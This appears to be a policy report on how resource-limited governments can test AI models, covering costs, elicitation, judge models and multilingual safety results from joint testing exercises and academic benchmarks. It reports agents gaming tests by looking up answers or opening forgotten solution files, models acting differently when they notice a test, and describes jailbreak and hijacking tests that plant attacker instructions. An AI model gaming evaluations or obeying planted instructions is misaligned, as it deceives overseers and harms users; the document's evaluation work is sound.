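An evaluation starts with a decision that somebody has to make. France's institute, INESIA, advises testers with little money to settle first who will use the result and which result would change what happens next. That advice appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took that name in 2025. If the health ministry will launch its pregnancy chatbot in Hausa whatever the midwives find, it shouldn't spend money on the test. It would do better to agree in advance not to launch it if more than, say, 2% of replies about bleeding are dangerous.

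A government purchase is a natural time to make such a decision. The US standards agency, NIST, lists an agreement under which the American institute supports evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. Nigeria's NITDA, which must approve larger federal purchases of AI systems, could require a test before giving that approval, without waiting for the e-governance bill.

Next, testers define what they are measuring. The ministry cares whether a reply is safe for a frightened woman with a basic phone. A multiple-choice exam measures knowledge of obstetrics, but a model could get every question right and still send her a page of English jargon. The Network advises testers to write down why a test's tasks represent the real-world ability they care about, and to read some of the questions themselves.

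Ready-made tests, known as benchmarks, are plentiful, and two free software packages, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, include many of them. But many benchmarks no longer distinguish good models from very good ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), five models all scored between 97% and 100% on the same set of high-school mathematics contest problems. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the American institute's name until recently.) Old questions also end up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Testers can reduce that risk by keeping some questions private.

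Testers also need access to the model, which for a closed model means an account with the developer or a cloud company. They should record the exact version, the supplier and whether the safeguards were on. The supplier matters because some companies serve a compressed copy that gives worse answers than the original.

Elicitation is easy to underestimate. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a short instruction from the developer on how to lay out the answer. Without that instruction, scores fell by 5 to 10%. A tester who left it out would have reported the model as weaker at mathematics than it was.

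Testers who try many instructions can also overestimate a model's ability. If they choose the instruction that did best on the final questions, its score is partly luck. The Network recommends splitting the questions. With 400, a team might experiment with three or four, tune its instructions on about 300 and leave the last 100 unseen until everything else is fixed. The Network calls ignoring this rule one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

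Testers should start with a small run, because a bug found after 20 questions wastes less work than one found after 20,000. They should put each question to the model several times, since its answers can vary even with its randomness setting at zero. They should also keep every question and answer, because an average score may not show that the model refused half the questions or misread the format.

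Software can mark multiple-choice answers. For free-text answers, testers often use LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model grades another model's answers against a written marking scheme. People also grade a representative sample, and the testers compare the two sets of marks before relying on the judge's marks for the rest.

A test report should give the method, the limits and a margin of error. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that testers should check quality even when money is short and state the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. They couldn't agree on what a tester short of every resource should do first, and listed that as an open question. INESIA's approach is to start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something.

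### A month of reading

Suppose the ministry collects 699 questions that a pregnant woman might send and puts each one to the chatbot in English, Hausa and Yoruba. It gets 2,097 replies. If a midwife needs four minutes to read and mark each reply, the job takes about 140 hours, or a week of work for four midwives.

At $20 an hour, the reading costs about $2,800. Translating the 699 questions into two languages, at five minutes per translation, adds about 117 hours and $2,300. Having a second midwife mark every reply, so that the ministry can see how often two professionals disagree, brings the total to around $8,000. At 500 tokens each (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one), the replies come to about a million tokens, which cost tens of dollars even with an expensive model. An engineer also has to write the script that sends the questions and stores the replies, which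 takes days with existing software.

This is enough to find a large problem but not a small one. If 10% of the 699 Hausa replies are unsafe, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. A three-point gap between Hausa and English could be due to chance.

Asking every question five times produces 10,485 replies, which take 699 hours to read. The ministry could have a language model grade them all and midwives mark a tenth as a check, which would take them about 70 hours. But the grading model may also be weak in Hausa, so the midwives' sample would have to be large enough in each language to reveal that.

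The ministry should send its questions to the finished chatbot, with the local firm's instructions in place, rather than to the American model alone. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for this because people use a whole application, with its own filters, documents and tools. Such testing requires technical and operational skill as well as the midwives' knowledge.

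Testers can check how a model responds to malicious requests in much the same way. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It sent them plainly, then again with a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Trying every jailbreak on every request would take only 900 replies per model. Any of the four governments could run the same test with its own requests, for instance about fake loan messages or Aadhaar fraud. It should warn the developer first, because companies sometimes suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

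With only 30 requests the result is a rough screening, and a determined criminal will try more than 30 jailbreaks.

### Agents in a pretend office

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and works through many steps by itself. Testers have to build a safe place for it to act.

CAISI's test of "hijacking", for example, puts an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attacker's instruction in this material and record whether the agent obeys it instead of its user. In July 2026 they combined four tasks an attacker might set with three hiding places, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model. None of those attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's own software kept refining did succeed, although GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models. A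 clinic that lets an agent read patients' messages and book appointments faces the same risk, since anyone can send it a message.

Agents also find shortcuts. The Network's examples include looking up the answers online and opening a solution file that a tester forgot to delete. Some models behave differently when they notice signs of a test. The main defence is the tedious work of reading the records of what the agent did, which engineers have to do especially for runs that went wrong.

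CAISI published enough of its test settings to allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. One of its benchmarks is based on 285 hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI (2026) allowed up to a million tokens per puzzle when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer charged $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written. If the model used the full allowance on every puzzle, one attempt at each would cost roughly $500 to $1,000, though CAISI counts different kinds of token at different weights, so the range is approximate. For a closed model at ten times the price, with five attempts per puzzle, the cost would be $25,000 to $50,000.

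Salaries cost more than that, because simulated environments break and need a permanent team. SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a speaker's biography, mentions fifteen engineers and PhDs in the department that tests AI at LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. France already had that team when it created its new institute, INESIA. According to LNE (2025), INESIA organised existing French research on AI assessment, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency and the public computer science institute. Kenya's standards bureau and South Africa's research council are similar bodies to LNE, but nobody has published evidence that either has fifteen people who could do this work.

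### What a state can learn without the developer

The United States has repeatedly tested Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help. It tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and, as CAISI reported, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of that model's release. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer.

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from the website Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud GPUs, without using the developer's own service. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then ran its own tests.

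These tests were worth the effort because developers choose which scores to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro roughly matched the American models of two months earlier, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop any that gave awkward results, and the set included some that nobody outside had seen. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, put its model between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on coding, but CAISI found it well below an older Opus version on a private software test.

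CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score with a method borrowed from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which depends only on the gap between the two. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

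In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for known flaws in a web browser's code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results understate the danger because CAISI didn't test a copy of the model edited to remove its refusals.

A South African or Indian team might want to ask different questions from the United States, which was testing its main rival's products. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* includes the global spread of Chinese models and risks to American national security among its headline findings. The later reports look fair enough. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American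 model on five of seven benchmarks. But a ministry choosing a cheap model to host domestically would also need to know how it advises a farmer in Zulu, which none of these findings cover.

The results also go out of date quickly. In its report of 1 May, CAISI ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had tested. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and overtook it.

Hardware is a modest obstacle for this kind of work. India has cheap chips through its national AI mission, and the other three countries could rent the same kind from a cloud company at a higher price. Engineers who can set up a large model properly, and who could also run the agent tests, are harder to find.

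### Testing for dangerous abilities

Some tests need people who could carry out the dangerous task themselves. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, a tester has to know which details matter and which plausible-sounding steps would fail. The same applies to attacks on industrial control systems.

Specialists can test a model by writing tasks from their own work and grading its attempts. Another method, the human uplift study, compares people who have the model with people who have only the usual tools, such as an internet search. Suppose 60 biology graduates, half of them with the model, each spend two days planning a laboratory procedure, and specialists take three hours to grade each plan. The volunteers would work 960 hours and the specialists 180, for a total of 1,140 hours, about eight times the work of reading 2,097 chatbot replies. Before the study starts, the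 team also has to design the task, get ethical approval and find a safe stand-in for the real hazard.

Institutes rarely publish what such a study costs. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that in 2025 AISI offered outside researchers up to £200,000 (roughly $250,000) per project for work on AI misuse and other security questions. That is a fair guess at the scale of the cost, and it is around thirty times what the midwives' test cost.

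The three kinds of test compare roughly like this.

| Test | Access | People | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, through a public interface | An ordinary account | One engineer, plus translators and readers for about a month | Tens of dollars | Under $10,000 besides the engineer |
| Agents, in a simulated environment | A programming interface or downloaded weights | A small permanent team of engineers | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a run | Mostly salaries |
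| Expert-level danger in biology or hacking | A version with safeguards off, ideally before release | Specialists whom the state trusts with secrets, as well as the engineers | At least as much as for agents | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars a study |

The leading institutes spend most of their budgets on employing such people permanently. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of Britain's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and reports a request to Congress to raise it to $28 million, partly for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats. Recent figures for Singapore's institute are hard to find, but in 2022 the government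 committed S$50 million, to be spent over several years, to the university centre behind it.

The Safe and Trusted AI part of India's mission has roughly $440,000 a year for all its projects, a twenty-fifth of the American institute's budget. The other three governments have published no comparable figure.

The American case also suggests that results depend on more than money. On about $10 million a year, CAISI produced the most detailed public tests of Chinese models. It then had problems that money alone would not have prevented. Its last two directors left, the first within days of being hired and the second after a few months, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that its staff now report informally to the White House. The institute has also been renamed the Center for Advancing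 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Governments that planned to rely on American results instead of running their own tests have less to read than they did in the spring.

### Who sees a model before the public does

Britain and the United States have pre-release access to frontier models, but there is no record of any of the four countries having it. This access gives testers time to report a fault while the developer can still fix it easily. It usually comes with other help, such as a version of the model with fewer safeguards and engineers who can explain odd results.

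CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how much access affects test results. To measure ability, CAISI used copies of the leading American models that the public can't get. These copies ran without the external filters that block certain requests, but kept the refusals trained into the models. One was Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, which achieved 57% of the available goals in a benchmark of browser exploits, against 38% for Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A government with only a public account could not have tested Mythos Preview, and would probably have underestimated Opus 4.8 because the filters would have stopped some attempts.

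Deeper access may soon matter more. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests models, warned that governments without it may struggle to verify claims about whether developers could lose control of a model. If a model can tell that it is being tested, good answers through a public interface are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Access to models before release depends on goodwill, and in 2026 even Britain learned that it could lose that access. In July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked both developers to keep new models from British testers until it was sure that American systems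 were secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had already declined once that month to submit a model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

So an institute with £66 million a year, the backing of a close American ally and three years of cooperation with the companies could lose access to new models because of one request from Washington. A new institute in Abuja or Pretoria would start with none of those advantages. It couldn't easily copy the American voluntary framework for testing frontier models either, because the White House finalised it in August but hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

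Caution about sharing is reasonable, because testers with early access could leak a model's weaknesses, or thieves could reach the model through the testers. A report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) covers how to manage these risks while giving outsiders the access they need. A government asking for access would have to show that it can protect what it receives, which means secure computers, vetted staff and a record of keeping secrets. None of the four countries has published such arrangements for AI testing.

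The Paris Peace Forum (2026) wrote in a paper on AI and cyberattacks that most governments depend on foreign developers' goodwill even to understand the risks those developers create. It blamed how money is allocated more than a shortage of money, because every team tests with its own benchmarks, access and computing, and nobody can compare the results.

Lack of early access matters less for a public service. A ministry that controls its own chatbot can test a new model after release before switching to it. It can't do that for the chat apps people download themselves.

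### Where the four countries stand

All four governments could probably run the midwives' test within a few months if a minister asked for it. They have clinicians, speakers of the languages and enough programmers. They lack published results, and in three of the four countries there is no sign that anyone has been told to produce them.

| Country | Safeguard tests | Agent tests | Expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
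| South Africa | Probably able; no government test on record | Possible at universities; no known team | No evidence |
| Nigeria | Probably able; the state's AI centre has published a language model | Doubtful without hiring; staff numbers unknown | No evidence |
| Kenya | Some practice through the Network's joint tests | Unclear whether it could run one alone | No evidence |
| India | Able; outside researchers are writing suitable tests | Probably able, with chips and engineers available; no team has the job | No evidence; some of the skills exist |

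Kenya has the most practice, but if outside researchers carried out its share of the joint tests, it could lose that ability when their contracts end. The envoy's office could show whether they did by publishing a list of who worked on the tests and what each person did.

Of the four countries, India has the most resources for testing, and a team of fifteen, like LNE's, would cost little compared with the mission's other spending. But India still has no single group responsible for responding when a new model appears.

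Nigeria's and South Africa's testing capacity is harder to judge without staff numbers. South Africa's universities could probably supply researchers, but a good machine-learning group can't serve as a testing team unless someone pays it to do routine work such as reading logs and rerunning old tests.

Dangerous biology is the one area where governments already employ some of the specialists needed. South Africa and India both have laboratories of the highest biosafety level, at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases in Johannesburg and the National Institute of Virology in Pune. Their scientists could tell a useful answer from a plausible wrong one, but they would still need a model with its safeguards off. They could practise on an open-weight model with its refusals removed, though this would require strict security because the modified model could itself be misused.

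Security services may know more than the public record suggests. India's in particular have reason to study how foreign models help with hacking, and they would not publish the results. If they have run such tests, the results could inform national defence, but a health regulator or competition authority would probably never see them.

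## Do tests run elsewhere hold for local languages and uses?

Britain, the United States and Singapore publish some of their test results, so a ministry in Abuja or Pretoria can read them for free. Whether the results apply there depends on what they measure. A model that can write working attack code for testers in London can write the same code for someone in Lagos. But English-language tests are a poor guide to other things the ministry wants to know, such as whether the model refuses to help a fraudster who writes in Hausa or gives a pregnant woman correct advice in isiZulu.

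### Ten languages, up to 699 prompts

The most detailed government evidence comes from a joint testing exercise that several members of the Network designed and carried out together. They finished it, their second, in February 2025. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), they gave the same prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. These were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which is spoken mainly in two southern Indian states.

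Singapore's institute led the exercise, ran every test on its own Moonshot software and wrote the marking guide. The other members mostly supplied people who could read the languages. They translated prompts or corrected machine translations, then marked the replies in one to three languages each. Kenya marked Kiswahili. India isn't a member, so a Canadian team marked Telugu. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own equipment.

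The prompts came from three public datasets and mixed attempts to draw out harmful replies with innocent questions.

| Harm category | Prompts | An acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Safely handles an attempt to override the model's instructions |
| Privacy | 148 | Doesn't help anyone expose private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Doesn't help with plagiarism or piracy |
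| Violent crime | 100 | Doesn't encourage or enable violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Doesn't encourage or enable crimes such as money laundering |

Some languages received only part of this set, so 699 is the maximum. A third language model judged each reply, and human markers then decided for themselves whether it was safe and relevant. When they disagreed with the model, their verdict counted.

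The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of replies that the markers judged safe and relevant. Averaged across languages, it was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, though the institutes didn't reveal which was which. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the rate in English. Both models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable reply to only about half of those prompts.

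English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models' rates differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would want to see the Kiswahili scores before the English ones.

In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes asked readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. Its members mainly wanted to learn how to test across languages. The two models also date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

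### What the Kiswahili and Telugu markers saw

Kenya's team found that the models often misunderstood Kiswahili. Some replies mixed it with English or were entirely in English, and others answered a different question or repeated the prompt. When asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't help someone whose account has been stolen.

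Refusals were also less reliable in Kiswahili. In some cases where the English reply was a clear refusal, the Kiswahili reply gave part of the harmful answer before declining. In one reply, the model promised to keep a word secret but then revealed it. The judge model also had trouble with Kiswahili, marking a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal. The chapter on Kiswahili gives examples but few counts, so it is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur.

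The same four people seem to have done Kenya's share of both this exercise and the next, judging by the order of names in the two contributor lists. Neither list gives their employers, so they may be outside researchers.

Replies to Telugu prompts were worse. More than 75% of one model's replies were in English, and many contained invented material unrelated to the prompt. The markers often had to label such replies harmless because they contained nothing dangerous, though a farmer who gets confident but invented advice about a pesticide could still come to harm. The Canadian team thought the most appropriate reply to most of the prompts was to say that the model didn't understand the language, but the models rarely did so.

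The judge model and the human markers disagreed on 15.0% of Telugu replies and 18.9% of Japanese ones. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, though not in Kiswahili. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge model tended to accept such replies because of the warning.

### How large a gap means something?

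A gap between two languages' scores can be due to chance, because another set of prompts would give slightly different scores. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% margin of error, which is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an acceptability rate *p* measured on *n* prompts. At 85% on 100 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 7 points either way. When testers compare two languages as separate samples, the margin on the gap is √2 times as large because both scores are uncertain.

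| Prompts per language | Margin on one score of 85% | Margin on the gap between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one small category) | 7.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 251 (jailbreaking) | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 699 (the full set) | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

A gap of 10 to 15 points on the full set is far too large to be due to chance. Within a single category of 100 prompts, a 10-point gap is borderline and a 15-point gap is probably real. The 31-point difference between the models in Kiswahili is well outside the margin of error even with 100 prompts.

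The scores came from one run per language, and a repeat would change some replies. Trial runs in English and Japanese gave consistent totals, so this probably has little effect on the averages. It matters more for a single prompt, which a model may refuse once and answer the next time.

Marking errors are harder to deal with, because they don't shrink as the number of prompts grows. When the Japanese institute tested one model, human markers found 81 unacceptable replies among 400. The judge model found only 41 of these and flagged no acceptable ones. It therefore rated 90% of the replies acceptable, compared with 80% for the human markers. That 10-point error is as large as many of the gaps between languages. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error would have fallen below 1 point, but the judge's score would still have been about 10 points too high.

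The 15.0% disagreement in Telugu could distort a score by 0 to 15 points, depending on whether the judge's errors cancel out. Using human verdicts avoids this problem but creates a smaller one, because people marking different languages don't always apply the same standard. A single native speaker marked the Telugu replies, and the French and English markers reached opposite verdicts on some nearly identical replies. Still, when a prompt received different verdicts in English and another language, the replies differed in more than 80% of cases, so inconsistent marking wasn't the main cause.

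Testers can measure the gap in refusals between two languages more precisely, with the same number of prompts, by putting each prompt to the model in both. Some requests are harder to refuse than others in any language, so if a team uses different prompts for each language, one set may happen to be harder. Using the same prompts removes that difference, and the measured gap then depends only on the prompts whose verdict changes between languages.

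South Korea's institute published a comparison of this kind from the Network's third exercise (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Of 239 pairs, 62 passed in both languages, 118 failed in both, 50 passed only in English and 9 passed only in Korean. The pass rate was 47% in English and 30% in Korean, a gap of 17 points. The margin of error on that gap would be 8.6 points if the two scores came from separate samples. With pairing it is 1.96 × √(50 + 9 − (50 − 9)²/239)/239, or 5.9 points. There are more pairs than tasks, so the pairs must combine results from two models, which makes both margins slightly too small.

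Pairing helps only if the translated prompt means the same thing as the original. In the earlier exercise, the Malay version of a request to "forge" handwriting used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. The midwives checking the ministry's chatbot would have the same problem if a translator turned "bleeding" into a word that women in the north of the country use for something else.

### Agents in nine languages

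The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests of hacking ability.

Each language had 156 tasks. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, as in CAISI's hijacking test, the user's request was innocent but an attacker had planted an instruction. The rest were innocent but risky, such as sending a file to someone whose name matched several contacts. The agents used simulated tools.

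Kenya's team wrote ten of the tasks and the tools that went with them. These tasks covered fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and some involved M-Pesa, a mobile payment service from the phone company Safaricom. For the Hindi version, Singapore's translators replaced Safaricom with Airtel and some bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system.

Pass rates were low in every language. A larger closed model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open-weight model passed 14% to 35%. Across both models, English averaged about 40%, Hindi 37% and Kiswahili 35%. With so few tasks, the gaps between these three averages could be due to chance.

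| | Hindi | Kiswahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and marking | Singapore | Kenya | Canada |
| Larger closed model passed | 48% | 51% | About 25 points less than in English |
| Smaller open-weight model passed | 26% | 20% | About 10 points less than in English |
| Smaller model replied in the right language | 71% | 74% | 48% |
| Judge models disagreed with people | 25–52% | 38–42% | 35–40% |

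The Telugu gap for the larger model is too big to be due to chance. In one of the Kenyan tasks, a user asked the agent to pose as a Safaricom employee and trick a customer. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu.

A low pass rate doesn't always mean that an agent did something dangerous, because agents also failed if they couldn't complete an innocent task. In English, this happened in about 30% of such tasks. Some failures came from faulty tools or translations. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which could have changed their behaviour. The French team concluded that a single pass rate covering all three kinds of task is extremely hard to interpret.

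The breakdown for Kiswahili is more useful, but it rests on very small numbers. On 13 fraud tasks in which an attacker had planted an instruction, the larger model passed all 13 and the smaller model passed none. Even with a perfect score on 13 tasks, the true pass rate could be as low as about 75%. The Kenyan markers also saw the larger model share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking, which is more useful for a clinic to know than the average.

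The judge models were much less reliable here than in the earlier exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases across all languages, and on around 40% in Kiswahili. A government that wanted to test agents cheaply in an African language couldn't safely leave the marking to software.

### Newer models in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and isiXhosa

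Academic researchers have since tested much stronger models. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and several African languages. They sorted the replies into refusals, harmful help and "deflections", which are off-target replies that neither help nor refuse. Some requests were translated from a standard English set, and others were adapted from the same set to African settings, with local places and institutions. This table shows the share of plain requests, made with no attempt to trick the model, that each of two models refused.

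| Language | GPT-5.2, standard | GPT-5.2, adapted | Claude Opus 4.8, standard | Claude Opus 4.8, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 90% | 94% | 78% |
| Kiswahili | 100% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Hausa | 93% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
| Igbo | 95% | 80% | 89% | 69% |
| Yoruba | 79% | 79% | 85% | 78% |
| isiXhosa | 95% | 83% | 79% | 71% |

For these two models, refusal rates in Kiswahili and Hausa are now close to those in English. Yoruba and isiXhosa lag on the standard requests, though each figure comes from 100 prompts and could be several points off. The drop in refusals on requests adapted to African settings is more surprising, because it happens in English too. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94% of the standard English requests but 78% of the adapted ones. An American test would miss that weakness, whether run in English or translated into Hausa.

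Across all 16 models, the average share of harmful help rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in African languages. Refusals fell much further, from 78.1% to 62.7%, and deflections made up most of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, hardly ever gave harmful help in any language, but it deflected 44% of requests in African languages, twice the share it deflected in English.

These figures depend on a judge model, GPT-4.1. Native speakers checked 1,500 replies and agreed with its labels 80% of the time in Kiswahili, 70% in Hausa, 61% in Yoruba and 58% in Igbo. Two newer judges did only slightly better on average, and both did worse in Kiswahili. The figures are therefore rough, especially for Igbo.

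*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger test covering ten African languages, including Kiswahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and isiZulu. The researchers used a language model to write scenarios for each country, then paid native speakers to check whether the scenarios were realistic, label the prompts and correct the translations. Each scenario had two harmful requests and two innocent ones, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

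GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 87.8 and 82.7. The quality of their language fell further, from 99.0 to 86.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 93.3 to 69.0 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna. Small open-weight models, the kind a ministry could most easily host itself, did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 for handling risk in English and 32.2 in the African languages.

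A government might be able to narrow that gap. When Azime and colleagues retrained a small open-weight model on their data, its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The Lacuna Fund and Google's philanthropic arm funded the team, which included researchers at the universities of Lagos, Ilorin and Cape Town. Nigeria and South Africa therefore have people who can build such tests, though neither government commissioned this one.

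Comparable tests of 2026 models in Hindi and Telugu are harder to find. India has many more speakers to recruit as markers than any African country, and the benchmarks AI4Bharat is writing should help fill the gap.

### When a refusal is only confusion

A model's weak grasp of a language can distort its safety score. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful Hausa prompts and recorded a refusal rate of 100%. But it rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, because the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless Hausa prompts.

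*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and its Yoruba result looks like the opposite. Three older open-weight models never refused a Yoruba prompt, though they had refused many English ones. Here too, when replies did little harm, it was often because the models had understood the prompts poorly. Poor comprehension can produce a score of 0% or 100%, depending on whether testers count a muddled reply as a refusal.

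Testers can fix this with little extra work by adding harmless questions, counting muddled replies separately and reporting how often the model understood the question. The ministry's midwives would do this anyway, since they would be reading answers to ordinary questions from pregnant women.

A model can get better at a language without becoming safer in it. Akinode and colleagues found that a newer version of xAI's Grok gave far fewer off-target replies to requests written locally in Amharic than an older version did, but slightly more harmful help. If a government tested a model in Yoruba in 2025 and found it harmless, the model may only have been bad at Yoruba, and its successor will probably be better at the language.

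### Accuracy in the language and in the clinic

A model that refuses harmful requests in a language may still give wrong answers in it. *AfrIFact* (2026) tests how well models check claims about culture and news when given evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 98 or 99 out of 100 in English, 82 to 87 in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and isiZulu, and only 71 to 73 in Kiswahili, its lowest score among the ten African languages tested. Yet it refused more standard harmful requests in Kiswahili than in any other language in the table above. The claims may not be equally difficult in every language, but nobody could have predicted the Kiswahili score from the refusal rate.

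One cause of such gaps is that some local languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text for training and testing models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), whose team overlaps with AfriGuard's, found that African languages made up less than 0.5% of the documents in a large multilingual collection used to train models. It rated 15 African languages as fully ready for safety benchmarks, including Kiswahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, isiZulu, Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin. "Ready" means that enough data, benchmarks and speakers exist to build a test, not that models work well in the language. Xhosa and Tswana are a step behind. Kikuyu, Luo and Kamba, which millions of Kenyans speak, are further behind, as is Kanuri in north-eastern Nigeria.

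People also use models in ways that no set of prompts reproduces. A woman may send a voice note, mix two languages in one message, or leave out the most important symptom because she doesn't know it matters. Studies in clinics can capture some of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one.

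That is better evidence for Kenyan clinics than any benchmark score, although OpenAI had an interest in the result. It wouldn't justify launching the ministry's chatbot, because the chatbot would write directly to patients in their own language, whereas at Penda a trained clinician read the assistant's advice and could ignore it.

### What a ministry can take from London or Washington

Test results on dangerous abilities carry over best from one country to another. Someone in Johannesburg who wants help with a cyberattack can write in English or ask the model to translate, so the ability that matters is the model's best performance in any language. If an institute measures this well, its result holds wherever people can use the same model. This helps the four governments, because expert tests are the ones they are least able to run.

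A finding that a model can do something dangerous is more likely to hold in another country than a finding that it can't. In the hacking part of the third exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look weaker than they were. The choice of benchmark also affected the score more than any setting the testers varied. A South African agency that saw only "low risk" in a foreign summary would need to know which tasks the testers had set. Those tasks may not have included the frauds that South African criminals attempt, just as nobody had set a task about M-Pesa until Kenya wrote one.

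Results on safeguards carry over much less well. They vary with the language, the model and the local setting of the request, and a new version of the model can change them in either direction. A ministry can use poor foreign results to decide where to look, since safeguards that are weak in English are unlikely to be strong in Igbo. Good foreign results aren't enough to approve a product, and neither is a good accuracy score.

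Differences in law limit how well a test carries over to another country, even when the language is the same. The Canadian team that marked the Cantonese replies noticed that some copyright prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which came out of copyright in Canada in 2016 but remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, so a model that supplies the full text should pass in Canada but fail in Britain.

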